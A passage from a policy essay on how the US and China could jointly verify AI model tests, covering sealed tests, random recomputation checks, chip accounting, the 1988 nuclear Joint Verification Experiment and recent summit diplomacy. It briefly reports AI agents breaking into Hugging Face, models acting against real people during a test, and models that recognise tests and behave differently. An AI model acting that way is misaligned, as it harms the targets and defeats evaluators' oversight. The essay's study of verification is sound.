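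Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the trusted chip. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University, points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. But producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computing than the test itself, so sealed hardware is closer to practical use.

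### Checking that customers get the tested model

A developer could submit a harmless model for the sealed test and then serve a different one. A method called recomputation could catch this. The developer would record each request and reply, along with any random numbers the model used to choose its words, and publish a fingerprint of the records every day. An inspector would then pick entries at random, and a secure computer holding the tested model would run those requests again. If the replies did not match, the inspector would ask the developer why.

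Suppose 5% of the service secretly runs on an untested model, and a check always recognises it. Each random check has a 95% chance of missing the untested model, so 60 checks all miss it with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore finds it with a probability of about 95%. A smaller fraud takes many more checks:

| Share of requests served by the untested model | Checks for 95% detection if every check recognises it | Checks if only half do |
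|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The inspector must choose which entries to check after the developer has finalized the records. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it could send only those requests to the tested model, and the inspector would find nothing wrong however many entries it checked.

Honest developers will sometimes fail a check, because chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. If 1% of honest replies fail, an inspector who makes 60 checks has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for three failures before accusing a developer reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 2%. But it reduces the chance of catching the 5% fraud from 97% to 70%, so the inspector would need more checks to restore the original detection rate.

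Engineers have begun to build such systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines recomputation with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the checks. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

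The network taps could be a weak point if one side made them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a cluster of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. The operator could not then change its account of what went in and out without being detected. The fingerprints are only raw evidence, so someone still has to check that the computing behind them was correct and allowed.

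### Models that never reach customers

Random checks of the public records, or even a check of every entry, cannot find a model that serves only the company's own engineers, because its work never enters those records.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks for inspectors. They must check that the computing a developer declares matches its description, and that there is no undeclared computing. The second task requires accounting for all the work done in known data centres and looking for hidden ones.

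A data centre with 10,000 chips, for example, can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer's records account for 6.5 million, the other 700,000 could be idle time, repairs, or 972 chips working all month on a secret model. Even if power meters measured the centre's activity to within 5%, the work of 500 chips could go undetected.

Hidden data centres are even harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a secret site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips. At full load, the chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts. This single analysis does not establish the smallest detectable site, and few researchers have studied detection when the owner actively tries to conceal the site.

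A site that only runs a finished model can be far smaller than one that trains it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of 35 H100 chips, plus some more chips for working space. A government that had already trained a dangerous model could hide a copy in an ordinary office building. Verification could probably do more to detect or prevent the secret training of a large model than to find every copy afterwards.

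Training may also become easier to hide. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

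### Three approaches and six routes

Verification, like testing, needs a specific claim, such as that the model with a given fingerprint completed fewer than three of 20 simulated attacks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn aims into such claims and proposes three complementary ways to verify them, through oversight, proof and infrastructure.

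On-site inspectors and staff interviews are forms of oversight. The signed result of a sealed test comes closer to proof, because an outsider can check it without trusting the developer. Power meters and network taps are infrastructure. A test of a closed model might need all of these. The sealed test would establish the score, random checks would link that score to the public service, and inspectors would ask about other models.

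The paper's 12 authors acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They come from China, Europe and the United States, and the Chinese participation is notable because Cankaya found almost no community in mainland China working on verifying AI treaties. If only Americans designed the tools, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a back door. Shih and colleagues therefore also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust.

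Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, interviewed 18 experts and identified six routes to verification. Their report covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months:

| Route | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but suppliers may be untrustworthy and insecure chips may need replacing |
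| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help show whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected, confidential channel | Ready to start, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
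| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Fairly simple, but depends on whether people can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies and surveillance look for violations | Already in use for other purposes, but hard for a third party to confirm |

The first three could eventually give the most precise evidence, but until researchers make substantial progress, a determined cheat could probably get around them. The other three need no new technology. If each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But if the government gave the project to a small, loyal team, all three might fail for the same reason, and the chance could be little more than 40%.

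A government could also use verification devices against its own companies and citizens, and whoever controlled the devices could gain a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement that the devices made possible.

Harack and colleagues compare what governments could verify now with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They think states can already exchange knowledge about AI risks if the sender can accept the chance of misuse. Governments cannot yet verify rules for the computing inside data centres, but they could after those five years of work. One plan would combine new verification hardware with a data centre that both sides had checked and could use for private computations. Rules for AI in weapons would still be hard to verify by then.

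*How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal and commercial conflicts, or disputes over sovereignty, could stop verification before technical limits do.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear tests. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it for 16 years. Both countries claimed to respect the limit, but each accused the other of cheating. Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among American weapons scientists, records that about 160 accusations were on file in Geneva.

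Scientists could estimate an explosion's yield, the energy it released, from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the formula as:

magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield) + correction for the local rock

A and B were estimated from explosions of known yield. Because of the logarithm, a small error in the correction causes a large error in the estimated yield. If B were 0.8, an error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4.

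The correction mattered because hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, lets them through more easily, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. In 1965 American scientists had set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well, and the formula they used for Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons. They knew the Soviet figures needed correcting but disagreed about how much.

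The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole near the nuclear device and lower a cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and instruments record how quickly the cable gets shorter. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave at first, so scientists can calculate the yield from its speed. The physicist Lamb acknowledged that CORRTEX was more intrusive than seismic monitoring. It would bring foreign specialists and their cables close to a secret weapon.

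Soviet negotiators preferred seismic methods, which private scientists had already shown could involve some openness. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began setting up three joint seismic stations around Semipalatinsk in July 1986. The official talks went less well. Don Eilers, a Los Alamos scientist on the American delegation, remembered several two-week sessions in which the two sides mostly looked at each other across the table.

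In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out the methods together. The next month, 20 Americans flew to Semipalatinsk, the first to set foot on a Soviet nuclear test site. Armed guards surrounded their hotel and at first cut short a walk the hosts had agreed to. Soviet specialists then visited Nevada. The foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow on 30 May 1988. The agreement let both teams bring their own equipment to both explosions, according to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

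The scientists also had to agree on how shock waves travelled through the rock at each site. They measured rock samples from the explosion site and used the results in their calculations. Some feared their models would differ too much for the final yields to match, but when they compared their first rock measurements in July, they agreed closely.

The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second, Shagan, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. When the teams exchanged their Kearsarge data several weeks later, the measurements agreed well and gave yields with acceptable uncertainty. The Shagan measurements agreed similarly well. On the day of the second explosion, the American government declared in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive.

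The second claim was premature, because a cable near a nuclear device can pick up more than the speed of the shock wave. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, had sent two oscilloscopes to Nevada fast enough to record classified details of the device's performance. The agreement did not allow instruments that fast, and Eilers thought Mikhailov had sent them to show off Soviet technology. After the experiment, specialists from both countries designed devices that kept the cables from collecting classified information. They were still negotiating the technical details in October 1990.

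The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it entered into force on 11 December. Its verification rules provided for seismic and shock-wave measurements of tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Soviet teams later made their own measurements at American tests, including one called Junction in 1992.

The experiment settled whether both countries could use the method and accept the results. It could not show whether either had cheated in the past, because both hosts knew that foreigners would measure these explosions and had reason to keep them below the limit. In June 1988 the two countries exchanged data on earlier tests, which helped scientists correct their seismic estimates. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, but van der Vink and Paine found that all of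 them fell within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union had obeyed the treaty.

They also argue that the dispute was never mainly technical, and that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty of seismic methods because they wanted to continue testing. A joint experiment could remove that objection to the 1974 treaty, but it could not make the Reagan and Bush administrations want stricter limits. Governments that want to avoid an AI agreement could likewise keep finding faults in any method for checking it.

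### Why software is harder to check than an explosion

Seismic stations around the world can detect a 150-kiloton explosion. Even an undetonated nuclear weapon has physical traces. Von Hippel and colleagues report that in July 1989 a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from a warhead on the cruiser *Slava* from up to 70 metres away. A stored AI model emits nothing, and a computer running a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one running a harmless one.

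Yield is also a single physical quantity, and measuring it with a cable does not change it. A model's score, however, depends on its instructions, tools and computing budget, and the model may recognise the test and perform differently. Measuring yield also protected secrets better, since the teams did not need to know the weapon's design, whereas AI testers often need the logs or the weights as well as the score.

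A nuclear test destroys the device, so nobody can later swap it for another. After an AI model is tested, its developer can still copy it, retrain it or connect it to better tools. The result therefore goes out of date unless someone keeps checking what the developer uses. AI inspectors would need continuing access to records and machines, whereas nuclear inspectors could leave after the explosion.

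One advantage of software is that testers can repeat a trial thousands of times at little cost, whereas the 1988 teams had only two explosions to compare. The two countries could start with a public model whose score they both already know. Each country would put it through the sealed test while the other tried to steal the questions, substitute another model or fake the result. They could fix each weakness and repeat the test before any company risked its secret weights.

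## Getting rival governments to agree

American and Chinese scientists could try a sealed test on a public model fairly soon, but they would need their governments' permission. The two governments have held official talks on AI since 2023 but have agreed on little beyond the need to continue them.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Announced by one government | Discussed without a published result |
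|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A signed declaration on AI risks, with many other countries | – | – |
| Geneva, May 2024 | That the talks took place | Each side's complaints about the other | AI risks and how to govern them |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability", with nothing specific on AI | – | An official AI dialogue |
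| New York, 20 September 2026 | That the two sides discussed AI | An American proposal for incident warnings | Details of the warnings |
| Washington, 24 September 2026 | An AI dialogue, a further round in November and an incident channel | A shared decision to call AI "super intelligence" (US) | – |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Nothing specific on AI | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions (US); a plan for strategic stability (China) | AI safety and human control |

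The Bletchley Declaration is the only signed document on AI in the table, and it commits neither country to any particular action. Later that month Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and they held no second round. The statement on nuclear weapons that November was more specific, though unsigned. Each government announced the same principle when the presidents met in Peru.

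When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and China's president agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides also discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it.

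On 20 September Treasury Secretary Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report about trade from China's state news agency, Xinhua, has only one sentence on AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that four days after the meeting China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the talks in Geneva.

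The Washington summit produced matching announcements from the two governments. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced the US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, another exchange by November and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms all three. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments had also agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing and handling crises, but they had not yet signed it.

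The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" that day and again in November. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two sides may disagree only about the label. However, an official who took the term literally would prepare only for systems that surpass people and would leave out most of the dangers on China's official lists.

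### Whether the exchange on testing took place

On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to share ways of keeping human judgment in command. One aim, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

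The official accounts of Shenzhen offer no evidence that this exchange happened. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the article doesn't mention testing, guardrails or the incident channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's account either. Bessent described the trip's achievements on American television the next day, but AsiaOne's report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains no claim that the testing exchange took place.

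Officials may have exchanged documents in private. Yonhap suggested in September that the promised November exchange might simply be the presidents' meeting. Without a published agenda or participant list, outsiders can treat the exchange of testing practices only as an American plan.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase could cover anything from a promise to keep talking to a ban on releasing untested models. It is less likely to mean a ban, because Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen the same day that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he accepted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

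Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement. If Beijing confirmed it, it would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main business appears to be tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The trade talks therefore have a deadline, but none of these accounts gives a date for another round of the SI Dialogue. The G20 as a whole is unlikely to take up testing, because the American hosts have asked it not to govern AI, according to Stan (2026), in *US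 and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But the two presidents could use their own meeting to name the officials who will arrange the exchange that Bessent described.

### The incident channel

The two governments have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but neither has announced that it is working. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described it as planned on 11 November, more than six weeks after the Washington summit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

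The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan points out. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Bessent himself has described the threshold in two ways. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The choice could decide whether anyone sends a warning. In the table below, the first two events happened in 2026 and the other two are invented:

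| Event | Could it threaten national security? | Is it a serious incident involving a country's own model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Doubtful, since the target is a private company | Yes, for the United States |
| American models act against real people during a British test | Probably not | Unclear, since a British agency is running them |
| Criminals attack a power grid with a downloaded Chinese model | Yes | Yes, for China, but Beijing may not know |
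| A developer's private test shows that its new model can help design a pathogen | Yes | Perhaps not, since nobody has been harmed |

The last event matters most for joint evaluation. Tests are meant to reveal a danger before it causes harm, so a channel used only to report actual harm would leave out the most useful warnings. The two governments could solve this by listing the test results that require an alert.

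Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents would help clarify what had happened early in a crisis. He thinks the channel could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises, and that the two countries need only recognise their shared vulnerabilities to use it. This is a good argument for setting it up before they trust each other. But whoever answers an alert will need help from someone who can read a model's logs and someone who can speak for the government, and in both countries these are usually different people.

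Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have failed before. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Regular practice calls would show whether officials answer on an ordinary day, but not whether political leaders would let them answer during a crisis.

Another gap is that companies have no role, as Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok. A developer will often know about an incident before its government does. Some American companies seem willing to help. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting, and Amodei proposed a global alert system. Each government would still have to decide what its companies must report and how quickly. Otherwise, it could warn the other only about incidents it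 happened to hear of.

### Chip controls

Xi's main requests in September included looser controls on chips, according to Roytburg. But on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence.

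Xi still met Trump that week and called for coordination on AI safety, so talks are possible despite the controls. But the controls give Beijing a reason to ask for something in return, and a testing programme that relied on chip concessions could collapse whenever Washington changed its rules.

The two countries' new Board of Trade deals with non-sensitive goods, worth about $30 billion in each direction, so it can make progress while the dispute over chips continues. A testing programme could likewise begin with open-weight models, which both countries can already download.

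The controls could also get in the way of the tests. A neutral host in Singapore might need an American licence to give a Chinese institute time on advanced American chips, though Washington could write an exemption for agreed tests. A sealed test in China would be easier to arrange because China can already buy Nvidia's H200. That chip belongs to the Hopper generation, which has the necessary protected hardware, and Amodo used H200s in its verification pilot. China could therefore host its side of a trial on H200s if it were willing to trust them.

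### Distillation and spying

On 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks, three American agencies, including the NSA, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. The accused companies, which include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, make some of the Chinese models most worth testing.

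A spying dispute followed in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to him of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry rejected the allegation, and Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe that company or national secrets were compromised. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter in Shenzhen, which suggests that both wanted to keep it out of the talks.

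George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, thinks the two governments could take up distillation at later meetings, once they have built some trust. Postponing the issue would work for tests of open-weight models, since anyone can already study them. Tests of closed American models would raise it immediately, because the transcripts could themselves be used for distillation. If Washington believes that Beijing tolerates distillation by Chinese companies, it will not accept a promise that Chinese testers would keep the transcripts from those companies. For closed models, the two sides would need a sealed test that releases only the verdict.

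### Finance officials and divided governments

Economic officials lead the talks on both sides. Bessent brought the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to the New York talks, and He Lifeng oversees economic policy in China. They already meet regularly about trade, so talks on AI fit into an existing schedule. But their expertise is in tariffs, and they may be tempted to trade a safety measure for farm purchases or rare earths. Xinhua's report on the New York talks names no specialist in testing models.

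Bessent and He could address this by borrowing an approach from their trade work. The Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November, set up a working group on agriculture. The two officials could create a similar group on testing, with members from CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They would decide what the group may discuss and leave the technical work to the specialists. American and Soviet negotiators made little progress on nuclear testing until they let scientists try out the verification methods together.

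The officials in charge also have to speak for governments that divide responsibility for AI among several agencies. In the United States, the Treasury leads the talks, while the Commerce Department houses CAISI and writes the chip rules. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" for the classified tests, and the White House science office sets limits on international cooperation. Bessent had publicly described differences with Commerce Secretary Lutnick over chip restrictions, but after Shenzhen he played them down, saying that all officials were following Trump's instructions.

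In China, He negotiates, the commerce and foreign ministries announce results, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates models, while CnAISDA cannot commit the government.

Suppose the Treasury offered to show Chinese experts how CAISI scores a hacking test. The Commerce Department might object that the software needed an export licence, and the NSA might find that the method revealed part of its classified test. The Treasury would then have to withdraw its offer, which Beijing might take as bad faith. Each government could avoid this by having all its agencies approve a list of topics before the talks and naming one official who can speak for all of them.

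Cooperation also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact in September suggested an effort to make stability more durable. A working group on testing could serve the same purpose, because its members could keep meeting after the two presidents leave office.

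### Trump's opposition to global rules

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Within hours, Xi stood beside him and said that AI development must always be under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a similar contrast in Shenzhen.

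Kratsios, the White House science director, accepted the SI Dialogue but said that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An exchange of testing methods would be compatible with that limit, since it needs no international staff and does not oblige either country to accept the other's verdict. The matching 2024 statements on nuclear weapons are a useful precedent.

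More ambitious plans would run into Trump's objection. Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. The Trump administration might accept the ban, but verification could mean letting foreigners inspect American companies. It would more readily accept two national testing programmes that compare methods. Either president could end such an arrangement at will, which makes it less reliable but easier to start.

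### Safety as a pretext

Many people in China suspect that American concern about AI safety is partly a way to keep China behind. Chen told Lim and Kok that China sees an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in the competition. Other countries have similar worries. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned the Security Council against letting safety measures become a way to deny countries technology. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

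American officials have given China some grounds for this suspicion. A day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that Washington would use a bad result from a joint test to justify more chip controls.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council another reason to be wary of safety restrictions. During the OpenAI break-in, his team used an open Chinese model because the safeguards of closed American models had blocked its defensive work. This example shows that open models can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

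Equal treatment would reduce the suspicion more than assurances would. The two countries could test the same number of models from each side by the same method and release all the results together. China might also ask the United States not to use the results in decisions about export controls. The United States would probably refuse, since evidence of a serious danger might justify a control. It could more easily promise to show China any bad result and hear its response before acting.

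### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

Arms-control specialists generally use "strategic stability" to mean that no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or build up its forces quickly. Trump and Xi apply the term to their countries' whole relationship. In May the White House based this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September it had added "respect", which is also the first word in the version that Xinhua attributes to Xi.

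Chinese diplomats usually take "respect" to include respect for China's position on Taiwan. According to Xinhua, Xi asked the United States in Shenzhen to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. An American official might think that joint tests add to stability by preventing surprises, while a Chinese official might see an arms sale to Taiwan as a breach of stability and cancel the tests in response. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks over such arms sales in July 2024.

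The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, according to Xinhua. If the plan included joint testing, the tests would have the presidents' support, but either side could suspend them in a quarrel over Taiwan. A separate agreement between the testing institutions would probably last longer, especially if it required tests and incident warnings to continue during other disputes. Either government could still withdraw, but it would have to break a specific promise to do so.

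### The case against talking

A sceptic in Washington could argue that China would gain more from these talks than the United States. American experts could give away secrets through their advice and even their questions. Chinese developers are close enough behind that good advice on elicitation could help them catch up. If the American agencies are right that Beijing knows about the distillation, Chinese officials might also pass what they learn to the companies.

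China could also use the talks to gain time by continuing to meet, agreeing to very little and arguing that new chip controls would endanger the dialogue. American officials whose reputations depended on the talks might then play down Chinese misconduct. There is some evidence for this concern, since three years after Bletchley the two governments have no signed bilateral AI agreement and no incident channel known to be working. Harjani expects the proposed alert system to change little about the competition itself.

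The argument about delay is so far the weaker of the two. Talks delay the United States only if it holds something back while they continue, and it has not done so. It accused the Chinese companies of distillation sixteen days before the Washington summit and tightened the chip controls three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The risk of delay would be greater if the United States paused development or postponed a control in exchange for further meetings.

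The argument about information is stronger, but the United States has a lot to learn too. American developers already publish detailed accounts of their tests, while very few Chinese model releases come with a safety report. American officials could learn from the talks whether Chinese testers look for loss of control, whether any Chinese agency sees unreleased models, and who would respond to an alert. But, as with the expert exchanges Sheehan proposes, they would learn more about what China knows than about what it intends.

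A simple model shows when two self-interested governments would share something useful. Suppose each side reveals information at every meeting that costs it 2 units to give away and is worth 5 to the other. Each then gains 3 units per meeting. A side that listens but reveals nothing gains 5 once, after which the other ends the talks. If the chance of another meeting is always *p*, sharing pays at least as well as cheating when

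3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 5

which means that *p* must be at least 0.4. More generally, it must be at least the cost of giving the information divided by its value to the other side. With an 80% chance of another meeting, sharing is worth 15 units in total, three times as much as cheating. With a 25% chance it is worth only 4, so each side does better by keeping quiet.

The sceptic's prediction could therefore come true simply because both sides expect the talks to end. The Geneva meeting had no successor, and the SI Dialogue has no published date for its next round. A regular schedule would give both governments more reason to share, as would choosing subjects on which they lose little by sharing. If the loss fell from 2 units to 1, a 20% chance of another meeting would be enough to make sharing worthwhile. The model assumes that each side can recognise a worthless answer, which is another reason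 to have testing specialists in the room.

The sceptics are right to keep details of biological and hacking tests out of such meetings, because a single disclosure could do more damage than later meetings could repair. They have a much weaker case against comparing how testers check whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. The two delegations could write down their methods beforehand and exchange them at the same time. If the Chinese delegation handed over a blank page, the Americans would have given away one method and could stop there.

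## Deciding what follows from a bad result

Suppose a joint test shows that a new model can take over a well-defended network by itself. This finding makes nobody safer until someone acts on it, and the testers usually can't order anyone to act. The possible responses, roughly from least to most burdensome, are to tell the developer, warn the other government, fix the model and retest it, delay its release, restrict its use inside the company, or slow development in both countries.

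### Who could order what

| Response | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer | CAISI or any other tester | Any testing institute |
| Warn the other government | The White House or the Treasury | No office publicly named |
| Fix and retest | The developer, since CAISI can only ask | The developer, or the Cyberspace Administration for a public service |
| Delay release | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The Cyberspace Administration, for a public service |
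| Restrict internal use | The developer | The developer |
| Slow development on both sides | The president, by agreement with China, and Congress if the limits are to be law | The top leadership, by agreement with the United States |

The first two responses cost little money, though a warning to a rival reveals some secrets. A fix takes longer, and the retest needs new tasks, because a developer can train a model to pass the old ones without removing the ability they test.

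The American government has more power to delay a release than its laws suggest. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the agency's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, the United States can already hold back its AI companies, but Chinese officials who cannot see it doing so have no reason to hold back their own.

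The public arrangements are weaker. California and New York already require developers to test frontier models and publish a summary of the results, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but disclosure does not stop a release. In September, six companies signed an accord at the White House whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

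In China, the Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot from the public by withholding its registration. This power may not stop a company from publishing a model's weights for foreigners to download. The Communist Party's leaders could probably stop the company anyway. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. But the leaders' power has no published procedure, so a foreign government cannot rely on it when making plans.

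Neither country has a clear legal way to restrict a model that a company uses only internally. This matters because companies use their best models for research long before releasing them to customers. Delaying releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

### From a score to an action

The two governments could agree on a threshold, and on what happens if a model reaches it, before anyone knows the result. For example, if a model completes the shared network unaided in at least three of 20 attempts, its developer might have to withhold it until it passes a retest, and its government might have to notify the other within 72 hours. The governments would also have to fix the tools and the token budget, have the testers rather than the developer declare the result, and say what ends the delay, because a company that feared an endless delay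 would have good reason to dispute the score.

The choice of three attempts matters a great deal. Suppose the governments consider a model tolerable if it succeeds 5% of the time and dangerous if it succeeds 30% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of triggering the action is:

| Successes needed to trigger the action | Tolerable model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 64% | 99.9% |
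| 3 of 20 | 8% | 96% |
| 10 of 20 | Almost 0% | 5% |

With the threshold at ten, 19 out of 20 dangerous models would pass, and both governments could claim a clean record. With the threshold at one, the rule would stop nearly two-thirds of the tolerable models. Companies would complain, ministers would grant exceptions, and by the time a dangerous model appeared, everyone would be used to ignoring bad results.

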